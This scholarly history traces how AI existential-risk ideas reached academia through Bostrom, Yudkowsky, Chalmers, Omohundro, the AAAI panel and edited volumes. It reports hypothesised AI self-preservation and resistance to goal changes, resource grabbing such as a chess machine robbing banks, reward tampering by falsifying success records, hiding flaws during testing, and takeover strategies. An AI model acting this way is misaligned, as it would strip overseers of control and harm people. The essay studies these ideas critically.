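Yudkowsky was self-taught and had no university post. Bostrom, who knew him from the Extropians list, had several postgraduate degrees and by 2002 was working in Yale's philosophy department. That March he published the paper that gave existential risk its standard definition. It grew out of his talk at the Foresight Institute's 2001 gathering. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he told Foresight's readers about it and wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute. Bostrom's paper passed peer review at the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, but transhumanists had founded that journal, so the subject had not yet moved far beyond its first audience.

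### A definition, and a place for AI

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Car theft is personal and endurable, a recession is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

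Bostrom gave four reasons for treating existential risks separately from smaller ones. People cannot learn to manage them by trial and error, because nobody gets a second attempt. Existing institutions and moral norms developed in response to smaller disasters. Everyone benefits from protection whether or not they pay for it, so markets will supply too little. And if future generations count, the harm is far greater than the deaths of people alive at the time. None of these reasons depends on a particular technology, so an economist or a moral philosopher could work on existential risk without accepting that superintelligent machines were possible.

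Calamity Theory's *Endgame Philosophy* objects that the definition sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and gives less weight to planetary-scale violence if humanity could recover from it. Bostrom did count a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as endurable, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. A category for the very worst outcomes seems reasonable only if people remember that it was never meant to imply that all other outcomes are minor.

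He then divided existential risks into four groups, with names that play on a line of T. S. Eliot's about how the world ends.

| Group | What happens | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | A badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunches | People survive but never become "posthuman" | Not among the examples |
| Shrieks | A posthuman world realises only a sliver of what is desirable | A flawed superintelligence, a self-improving uploaded mind, or a regime that controls the first superintelligence |
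| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Not among the examples |

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, and badly programmed superintelligence came fourth of eleven. He put it below deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that people live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down, but above engineered viruses. His example was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This is Wiener's bottle factory on a larger scale. Bostrom gave the entry one short paragraph and did not explain why a machine would go to such lengths.

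He thought it would be misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he called this a subjective opinion. He also suggested three reasons why so few people had studied the subject: many of the gravest risks came from technologies that people had only recently begun to understand, the work was speculative and crossed disciplines, and thinking about extinction is depressing. The second reason is the most useful here, because universities organise jobs, journals and grants by discipline, and researchers whose subject belongs to no discipline have nowhere to apply.

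### An institute for three years

By 2003, Bostrom had moved to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow. According to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), the philosopher Julian Savulescu told Bostrom that James Martin, who had made his money in information technology, was planning to fund research on the future. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute's staff used to say that Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner, but Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

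The fullest history of the institute is its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers. Sandberg (2024) warned that the account was neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Ough quotes some of the institute's critics but also relied heavily on former staff, and Bostrom reproduces Ough's chapter on his own website.

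Sandberg thought the most surprising thing about the institute was that it had started at all. Academic funders like a subject to have prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and this one had none of them. Martin's money let the institute start anyway, much as Thiel's money helped the Singularity Institute. If Sandberg is right, the subject's entry into a university in 2005 depended heavily on one rich man's interests, because it could not get the usual academic funding. That supports the idea that the subject had lacked an academic home.

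The first grant was for three years, and until about 2008 the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They worked mostly on subjects other than AI. Their first large project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of improving human mental abilities. In 2007 they held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, and Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it the next year. The institute also helped start the blog *Overcoming Bias* through Robin Hanson, one of its research associates, so the Oxford philosophers were in contact with the online community from early on.

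Sandberg recalls that staff felt strongly constrained to write "academically legible" papers, and that outside members of the faculty sat on appointment panels and had to be able to follow a candidate's work. Some topics met with "sneers of derision". This is one person's recollection, but it is some of the most direct evidence that respectability affected what people wrote. The staff evidently learned to meet the requirement, because the institute produced 40 journal papers and five books in roughly its first 20 months.

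Sandberg's report describes AI as a major focus from the institute's earliest days, but also says that AI safety became one only around 2010. Both can be true if, as he puts it, staff had long talked about the danger without making it part of their academic research. By 2010, the work on human enhancement was ending and looked less important than catastrophic risks. Bostrom had also begun a book about existential risk in general in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest and became *Superintelligence*. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on AI safety.

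Ough connects the change with the end of an "AI winter", a period of little progress or interest in AI, and with advances in machine learning in the early 2010s. This may explain why the institute kept working on AI, but it explains the start of that work less well, because by Sandberg's account Bostrom's chapter was already growing too long soon after 2009. Sandberg also remembers that most mainstream thinkers at the time did not believe AI was progressing very fast.

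### A chapter among the asteroids

In 2008, Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Its chapters cover natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, along with pandemics, climate change, nuclear war, nanotechnology and totalitarian government. Martin Rees wrote the foreword. Yudkowsky contributed the chapter on AI, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", and another on the biases that distort people's judgement of such dangers.

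Yudkowsky begins his chapter on AI by warning that people think they understand the subject when they do not. They imagine a machine with human motives, then argue about whether it would be kind or cruel. He argues that human minds occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so we can infer very little about a machine's goals from the fact that it is intelligent.

He distinguished two ways in which designers could fail. They might choose a goal that turns out to be bad even when a machine achieves it, which he called philosophical failure. Or they might choose a good goal but build a machine that pursues something else, which he called technical failure. He illustrated technical failure with a possibly apocryphal story about researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well on their pictures, but it had learned to recognise the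 weather, because they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. Similarly, a machine trained to make people smile might do so while it was weak, giving no warning during testing, and then cover everything with tiny pictures of smiling faces once it was powerful enough.

The chapter also treats Good's intelligence explosion as a chain reaction. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each fission led on average to 1.0006 more. If each improvement that a machine makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 more, the process dies out after about 1,700 improvements. If the figure is 1.0006, the process keeps growing until something stops it. A tiny difference in this figure could therefore determine whether a machine stalls or improves faster and faster, and slow progress beforehand would not be much reassurance. The comparison shows how a sudden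 change could happen, but nobody could measure the figure for AI as the physicists in Chicago could for their reactor.

Yudkowsky had made most of these points online. The book brought them to people who would never have joined SL4, in a form that a lecturer could assign and a library could buy. It also let readers compare them with chapters by astronomers and experts on disease, rather than with the essays about uploading and immortality that usually accompanied writing on AI risk in books and websites about the singularity. A reader who accepted that asteroids deserved some attention even though an impact was improbable would find it harder to dismiss the risk from AI merely because it was unlikely.

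But appearing alongside a well-established risk didn't give Yudkowsky's argument any more evidence. Astronomers can count craters and estimate that an object a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in half a million years, whereas Yudkowsky had no record of past events to work from. AI was also only one of a dozen or more dangers in the book, which probably helped the work on it get published but left little room for it. Sandberg considers the book and a conference that year, where Yudkowsky also spoke, important in bringing together researchers on catastrophic risk, though he says AI was just one of several topics under discussion.

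Ough treats a later paper by Bostrom and Yudkowsky as the symbolic entry of Yudkowsky's ideas into academia. The Oxford chapters came earlier and are a better candidate.

### Chalmers numbers the premises

The next important step came from the philosopher David Chalmers, then a professor at the Australian National University. He was famous for his work on consciousness, above all for what he called the hard problem of explaining why brain processes come with any experience at all. He had read about the singularity on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. In 2009 the organisers of the Singularity Summit invited him to speak, and he turned his talk into an article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

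Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, observed that the discussion had so far taken place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He thought its speculative flavour might have put academics off, and that this was a shame. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument, in which each step holds only if no "defeater" gets in the way, is:

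1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. He said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within 30 years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

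Chalmers had two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be AI. The second was that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so people should be able to produce it too, and faster, because they can plan. Philosophers such as John Searle had argued that a machine could imitate a mind without having one. Chalmers disagreed with them, but he avoided the dispute by defining intelligence by behaviour. If a machine behaves superintelligently, its effect on the world will be enormous whether or not it understands anything.

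The argument for the second premise is that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but cannot readily be extended. Neither can brain emulation, because copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy more intelligent. Programs and learning algorithms can be extended, since programmers nearly always find ways to improve them.

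The third premise is Good's argument, which Chalmers showed depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If each gain is half the one before, intelligence levels off, a possibility Good had not ruled out. Chalmers thought larger gains more likely than shrinking ones, because Alan Turing was only slightly more intelligent than an average person, yet he designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The example is weak, because Turing did not invent the computer alone.

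He also tried to state the argument without the word "intelligence", since some researchers doubt that it names a single thing. The argument requires only an ability, such as programming, that helps a system build others with more of that ability, and a link between it and other abilities people care about. But that link might be weak, since better programmers aren't necessarily wiser or better at making peace.

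Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, because people or machines might choose not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would probably not prevent such research, for fear that another country would succeed first.

Chalmers's article is mainly about whether superintelligence will come, and less about whether it would be dangerous. He included human extinction among the possible results and discussed how designers might constrain a machine's values. Machines based on emulated or enhanced people would inherit human values, whose faults are at least familiar. Other machines would have whatever values their designers managed to give them, and Chalmers referred readers to the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* for what he called a far more extensive treatment of this problem.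 Probably few philosophers had come across that document before.

In the same year, Goertzel complained that he couldn't find a clear statement of the argument for AI doom and had to construct it himself. Chalmers gave a clear argument for the first half, that machines would become superintelligent, but not for the second, that they would then be likely to destroy humanity.

### Twenty-six replies

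The journal invited commentaries and published them over two issues. In his reply, also called *The Singularity* (2012), Chalmers counted 26 commentaries, with nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the authors. He judged that about four wholeheartedly endorsed the singularity, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. The editors had chosen whom to invite, including Ray Kurzweil, so the totals do not measure opinion in philosophy or in AI.

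Several objections were about the steps from AI+ to AI++. The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that a series of ever smaller increases may approach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each step as being at least a certain size, so the increases could not keep shrinking. This is correct, but a critic can then ask why there should always be another step of that size, and the answer is still the proportionality thesis.

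Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since human intelligence was already rising through cultural development and the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores. Chalmers replied that three IQ points a decade makes 90 points in 300 years, which would produce people cleverer than anyone alive now, but the gap between them and us would be nothing like the gap between a person and a mouse. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers could never create a more powerful class of machine. Chalmers answered that they might not need to, because a mouse and Einstein could belong to the same class. The prominent philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people's dependence on the internet was a more pressing worry. Chalmers agreed that other problems might matter more, but thought that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity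 within a century justified having a hundred or so people think hard about it.

Bostrom and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute raised a problem for the claim that people can reproduce what evolution did. Even if intelligence evolves on hardly any planets, anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on a planet where it did, so its evolution here is poor evidence that it is easy to produce. Chalmers thought there were partial answers, but concluded that the argument from evolution should take second place to the one from brain emulation.

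Dennett and so many others would probably not have written replies to an unknown author on this topic. Writing about the singularity might have damaged a junior philosopher's career, but Chalmers had little to lose, and readers who thought the idea silly had to explain why he of all people took it seriously. His reputation got the premises examined, though it had no bearing on whether they were true.

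The commentators included Bostrom, Yampolskiy and Shanahan, who all later wrote or edited books in the first wave. Shanahan (2012) asked how inscrutable a greater-than-human AI would be to people who did not share its form of life. Chalmers can't have prompted *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom had already begun, but the symposium may have encouraged Yampolskiy and Shanahan. It gave less support to work on AI risk itself, since Chalmers found that only three articles, by Goertzel, Hanson and Yampolskiy, were mainly about how to bring about a good outcome.

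### What the university added

Three of the eight first-wave books came from people connected with the Oxford institute. Bostrom and Armstrong worked there, and Müller joined through a programme on future technology that began in 2011. This is fairly good evidence that an academic base in the subject mattered, although the other five books were written without one.

Money was probably not the institute's main advantage over the Singularity Institute. The grants and gifts that Sandberg lists from before its large later grants total about £4 million over roughly a decade, or £400,000 a year. The Singularity Institute spent a similar amount in 2011, about $500,000. Salaries don't fully explain the advantage either, because Yudkowsky also had one.

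Yudkowsky could publish an essay the evening he wrote it and assume that his readers knew the previous ones, but an academic author has to satisfy referees who have read none of them, and a press wants a book that stands by itself. Bostrom spent about five years on his book and had no teaching duties. A study group at the institute discussed his drafts as he wrote, and some of those discussions became separate papers. Visitors also brought knowledge from outside the institute. In May 2012, the physicist David Deutsch came to a seminar and discussed the limits of technological progress with Bostrom and Eric Drexler, who had joined the institute the year before. A mailing list can offer criticism faster, but its members are self-selected, and nobody has to turn the discussion into a chapter.

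Universities also gave their researchers prestige. Journalists, officials and other academics would answer a letter from Oxford, though the institute's staff may have deserved their attention no more than Yudkowsky did.

In 2012 the philosophy professor Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Tallinn was already supporting the Singularity Institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been running the Oxford institute's administration, became the centre's first executive director, and Sandberg describes the centre and the institute as siblings. The centre started too late to have produced the first books, but it mattered to them because existential risk was now studied at Britain's two most famous universities and so no longer looked like the hobby of one unusual philosopher.

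### A precarious home

When the books came out, the subject still had only a handful of academic posts, nearly all temporary. The Oxford institute offered contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to about 30 per cent of the people it hired. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which made it almost impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. This was a problem for research on computers.

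The institute's research also had to follow its funders' interests. Between 2005 and 2016, about 60 per cent of its money came from the school that Martin had founded at Oxford, 20 per cent from the insurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. Amlin paid for research on whether insurers were endangering themselves by all using the same catastrophe models. Sandberg considered this work useful but not a natural fit. The institute received much larger sums only after *Superintelligence*, including £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018, and grew to around 40 people.

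By then relations with the faculty were poor. Sandberg blames rigid rules and slow decisions. He mentions a small grant that took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds, which left much of the £13.3 million unspent. But Ough quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Sandberg admits it neglected university politics. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, thought much of its work was low quality.

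In 2023 Oxford investigated Bostrom over his racist email of 1996 and concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. It closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says he was told that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email played no part in the decision. Publicly, Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. The subject alone probably did not cause the closure, because the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style, stayed open longer in the same faculty.

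## From conferences to edited volumes

Two of the eight first-wave books, *Singularity Hypotheses* and Müller's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, grew out of academic meetings. An edited volume suits a subject with few permanent posts, because each contributor can write one paper and then go back to other work. But an editor needs papers from a dozen or more people, and before 2008 academics interested in AI risk had hardly anywhere to meet.

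### Omohundro in Memphis

The first conference on AGI was held at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. Most AI researchers worked on specialised programs, but the people who met in Memphis wanted to return to the field's original aim of a machine with general intelligence. On the last day, Steve Omohundro of Self-Aware Systems, a company in Palo Alto, spoke about how such a machine would behave. Wang, Goertzel and Franklin (2008) edited the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence 2008*.

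In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a machine with harmless goals could still be harmful. He said that a machine will achieve more of its goal if it improves itself, but that it must be clear about what the goal is to do this safely. It will therefore tend to express its goals as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score, and to choose the action with the highest expected score.

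Omohundro derived several other tendencies from this. The machine will resist changes to its utility function, because a later version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. It will protect the system that measures its score from corruption and try to avoid harm to itself. It will acquire resources, since these help with almost any goal. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. They gave Good's scheming machine of 1970 the motive it had lacked, one that requires neither malice nor fear of death.

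Omohundro's claim that the drives would appear in advanced systems "of any design" is the easiest part of his argument to attack, because his reasoning is about machines that behave like the rational agents in economics textbooks, and a machine might be very capable without working that way. A less successful criticism appears in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), where a blogger at Utrecht University took Omohundro to be describing AIs "of the kind we already have", although he was writing about "sufficiently advanced" ones.

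### The field's own panel

Also in 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set up a panel to study the long-term future of AI. He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and the other 23 members included the machine learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng and the roboticist Sebastian Thrun. The panel did not include Omohundro or anyone from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute.

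The terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, mention Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, and call for a response to concerns about loss of human control. Leading AI researchers thus considered Good's argument as a group, more than 40 years after he published it. They discussed it by email and telephone for several months, and 19 of them met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. The chairs liked the association with the biologists' meeting held there in 1975 but saw few other similarities. The biologists had faced rapid developments and recently stopped some of their work, whereas AI researchers described their field's progress as disappointingly slow.

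*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the findings that August. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group that had studied these concerns proposed telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The summary does not include that rationale, and no final report seems to have followed. Because readers cannot check the panel's reasoning, the findings are better evidence of opinion in the field in 2009 than of whether AI is dangerous.

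The panel did not dismiss the subject entirely. Its members wanted better methods for checking the range of things a complex system might do. Some also asked for a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could study how likely one was. Members looking at shorter-term problems discussed malicious software that might learn about its victims and act in secret, and machines that could explain their reasoning. The group on ethics and law considered who would be liable for a machine's harmful decisions, and what might happen when machines display feelings they do not have.

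IJCAI (2009), a large international AI conference in Pasadena, gave the panel an hour on 15 July to present its work, according to the conference programme. Ten days later, *The New York Times* ran a story on the panel (listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*). Its headline, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", was nearly the opposite of what the panel had concluded.

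In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. Members found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. The subject was evidently not taboo among senior researchers, since the association's president could commission a study of loss of control. But the findings would have given a young researcher little encouragement to write a book about the danger, and none of the panel's 25 members wrote or edited a first-wave book. The panel's most lasting result was a plan to keep examining AI's effects on society for a century, which Horvitz (2014) traces back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

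### The machine ethicists

Meanwhile, philosophers had started a separate literature on machine ethics. Oxford University Press released *Moral Machines* by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen late in 2008, with a copyright date of 2009. In 2011 Cambridge University Press published *Machine Ethics*, a volume edited by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. Neither book is mainly about superintelligence. Machine ethicists were more often concerned with computers that would soon make decisions about patients or weapons, and would make them badly if nobody had considered the ethics.

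The literatures on machine ethics and AI risk overlapped more than Yampolskiy's later attack on machine ethics might suggest. Wallach and Allen (2009) told readers of their blog about the AAAI panel in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They also replied to Omohundro in *Singularity Hypotheses*, where Allen replied to Yudkowsky too. Machine ethics thus gave writers on AI risk some informed critics. Two of the most prestigious presses had published books on machine ethics by 2011, which weakens the idea that academic publishers were unwilling to take books about the behaviour of future machines.

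### Singularity Hypotheses

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, edited *Singularity Hypotheses* with three philosophers, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. Eden had chaired a track on the singularity at the 2009 European conference on computing and philosophy. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Call for Papers* mentions a possible special issue of a forecasting journal. The conference had another track on the singularity in Munich in October 2010, where Eden (2010) presented questions that he and his co-editors later put to the book's contributors.

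Shulman's *Singularity Call For Papers* advertised the Munich track to readers of LessWrong. He wrote that good papers could help "legitimate and cultivate the field", though poor ones might do the reverse, and that the Singularity Institute might pay for travel. So by 2010 at least some people in the community were deliberately seeking academic respectability. They had some success with this book, as people from the institute wrote three of the nine essays in its first two parts.

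Eden, Søraker, Moor and Steinhart called for essays for *The Singularity Hypothesis*, with abstracts due by 15 January 2011 and full essays by 30 September. They promised decisions by "30 February 2012" and hoped to publish by the end of that year. They had also hoped to include Chalmers's essay on the singularity, which their working bibliography, *References* (2010), lists as due to appear in the volume, but it appeared only in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

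The editors sent authors 15 questions, beginning with what exactly the singularity hypothesis claims and how anyone could refute it. The book has an overview and 19 further chapters, one of them a reprint of the AAAI panel's interim report. Seventeen of these chapters are followed by at least one commentary, usually by someone who disagrees. Robin Hanson replied to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky replied to two philosophers who thought technological progress was slowing down, and both Vinge and Kurzweil replied to the forecaster Theodore Modis.

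Muehlhauser and Salamon made the most careful case for an intelligence explosion in *Singularity Hypotheses*. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains, taking into account the resources used. They did not assume that machines would be conscious, and pointed out that a chess program pursues its goal well enough to beat people without being conscious. They also did not assume that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) would continue, or even that AI progress would accelerate.

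Other contributors focused on what might go wrong. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox agreed with Yudkowsky that few possible minds are human-like, and concluded that people may find a superintelligence's goals incomprehensible. James Miller thought that a company able to build a superintelligence would have economic incentives to make it unfriendly, and that its success might also destroy the value of money. Miller and Yampolskiy also wrote first-wave books of their own.

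Sceptics wrote six chapters. Modis argued that technologies grow along S-shaped curves, which look exponential at first but later level off. Diane Proudfoot compared belief in the singularity with religious prophecies of a coming transformation, and Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues compared it with a form of Christian faith that treats evidence as irrelevant. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepted that change was accelerating but saw no reason to expect the next step in evolution to matter more than earlier ones.

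These arguments are mostly about Kurzweil's forecast. They may be good objections to his date, but they have little bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. If progress slowed for 50 years and someone then built a machine as good as people at designing machines, Good's argument would still apply to that machine. The AAAI panel rejected Good's conclusion, but its report gave no reasons. The section on scepticism therefore contains no detailed answer to Muehlhauser and Salamon, although Hanson had supplied a short one after their chapter.

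Two commentators replied to the panel in the 2012 reprint of Horvitz and Selman's report. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, attributed the panel's caution to disappointment over the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, and warned that dismissing human-level AI could turn out to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's reply was milder than his 1993 essay. He agreed with the panel about improving collaboration between people and machines, and thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would get involved, mostly for happy reasons.

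Endorsers quoted by the publisher of *Singularity Hypotheses* praised the printed replies, and one welcomed a whole section of scepticism instead of "a token chapter". But Müller cited the replies as an example of "vitriolic exchanges" in a respectable publication. The editors had hoped that singularity studies would become "a rigorous scholarly discipline". Hardly anyone adopted that name, but the subject did become more academic over the next few years.

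### Oxford, December 2012

Müller's own book came out of a meeting at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012, held alongside the fifth AGI conference. The meeting was called "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI-Impacts). Bostrom's institute organised it after the AGI community made the first approach. *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller 2014) reports that the main AGI conference had about 150 participants, and that the vast majority stayed for the discussion of risk. The discussion therefore reached people trying to build general intelligence, an audience the subject had mostly lacked when Good wrote about it.

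Müller and Bostrom, who ran the academic side, received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after blind review. The two keynote speakers were Omohundro and the security expert Bruce Schneier, who spoke about trust. Müller then reviewed the papers again for the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. Omohundro's keynote and eight of the accepted papers appeared in its special issue in 2014.

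Three of the papers were soon among the journal's five most downloaded. The issue was downloaded about 20,000 times in its first year, which led the publishers to propose the book. Müller added new chapters by Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute and Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London.

The downloads show that people wanted to read about the subject, but not that the conference created the interest. The issue came out in the same year as *Superintelligence*, and a newspaper article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and others had appeared that May. Some readers probably found the papers because of that publicity. The publishers also took a fairly small risk, because they already had nine reviewed and edited papers that had proved popular.

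### The papers

Omohundro's chapter restated his 2008 argument using the example of a machine built to win at chess. More computing power would help it win, and money would buy more computing power, so the goal "motivates harmful activities like breaking into computers and robbing banks". He proposed building safe systems in stages, proving mathematically at each stage that the system would behave as intended. The proof would only be as good as the designers' description of safe behaviour, the difficulty Wiener had noticed in 1960.

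In the next chapter, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh tested five famous predictions about AI, including the Dartmouth proposal, Kurzweil's forecasts and Omohundro's own claims about drives. Müller reports that they judged the predictions poor, especially the optimistic ones. He evidently did not choose the papers to support one another. Ted Goertzel was more hopeful about forecasting and argued that progress over the next decade or more would increasingly depend on work towards general AI rather than specialised programs.

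Several authors discussed how to make a machine safe or moral. Miles Brundage argued that the nature of ethics itself seriously limits what machine ethics can achieve. Yampolskiy examined whether a machine might satisfy its utility function by a useless shortcut, such as altering its own record of success. This is in some tension with Omohundro's view that almost all such systems would protect that record from corruption. A machine whose goal was to change the world would need an accurate record, whereas one whose goal was only a high recorded score could achieve it with a false one.

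Ben Goertzel described an AI design meant to keep its original benevolent goals as it became more intelligent. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov started from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns to maximise reward in an unknown environment. They proposed that such an agent should instead learn values from more "mature" systems. Nobody then has to write the values down, but someone still has to decide which systems are mature enough to learn from.

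András Kornai thought that sufficiently rational machines would come to understand morality by themselves. He relied on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone acting for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being that action requires, and so, to be consistent, must respect the freedom and well-being of others. If this is right, the orthogonality thesis is wrong. But a machine might follow the reasoning and not care about being consistent, or it might deny that people are agents of the relevant kind. Anders Sandberg asked whether a computer emulation of a laboratory animal's brain could suffer, and whether it would have rights.

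Dewey's new chapter began where most of the others stopped. Suppose one careful team does learn to control a superintelligence. Other teams may be unable or unwilling to spend what it takes to do the same, so the danger continues. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, found four kinds of strategy that might plausibly end it:

- international coordination
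- a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own authority
- a project whose members use a powerful AI
- some other decisive technological advantage.

Every option except international coordination would give enormous power to a machine or a small group of people. The chapter is therefore also about politics, although few other contributors discussed who should hold such power.

### Bishop's case against the singularity

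The main dissent is the last chapter, Bishop's *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (2015). He argued separately that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight, and concluded that they will never match every ability of the human mind.

Bishop's argument about consciousness used his own thought experiment, "Dancing with Pixies". A computer that runs a program on a fixed input passes through a fixed series of states. Any physical object, such as a cup of tea, also passes through a series of states, and somebody could match them one by one with the computer's. If going through those states were enough to produce an experience, the tea would have the experience too. Bishop thought this absurd and concluded that running a program can't produce consciousness. Critics can reply that the match holds only for one input. A different input would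 have changed what the computer did, but nothing corresponding would have happened in the tea.

Bishop based his argument about understanding on John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written instructions so well that his answers look like a fluent speaker's. He applied this to neural networks that had learned to recognize cats in pictures, and noted that changes too small for people to see could make such a network misclassify an image. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose in his argument about insight. Penrose started from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. He held that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, and so cannot be following an algorithm. Bishop acknowledged that Penrose's argument had many critics.

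Bishop inferred that a person working with an AI would always be more powerful than that AI alone. He also asked why a robot without goals of its own would try to subjugate anyone, unless an engineer had told it to. But Omohundro's chess machine has only the goal its designers gave it, and the bank robberies follow from that goal. Even if Bishop was right that machines lack consciousness and understanding, he had not shown that they need either to outmanoeuvre people. Muehlhauser and Salamon had already argued in 2012 that a machine does not need a mind like ours to reshape the world, and Chalmers had set the question aside by defining intelligence through behaviour.

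Bishop's positive proposal is stronger. He thought that "artificial stupidity" was already an existential threat, because armed systems that react to one another can escalate a conflict before anyone steps in. As a small-scale example, he described two pricing programs on Amazon that responded to each other in April 2011 until a textbook about flies cost $23,698,655.93. Neither program was intelligent or wanted anything. His large-scale example was the border between the two Koreas, where South Korea had installed armed robots under human control and the North might respond with its own. Müller wrote in his summary that Bishop saw "no good reason to worry about existential risk from AI", which is true of superintelligence but omits his argument about artificial stupidity.

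### Was it the first?

*Singularity Hypotheses* is the main challenge to Müller's claim to have edited the first volume on AI risk, because it came out more than two years earlier. But only five of its 20 chapters are in the part on the dangers of superintelligence, and *Machine Ethics* was mainly about a different subject. The publisher describes Müller's book more narrowly as the first collection "dedicated to" the risks, which seems correct. If a book with a substantial section on AI risk counts, then *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden and his colleagues, was first.

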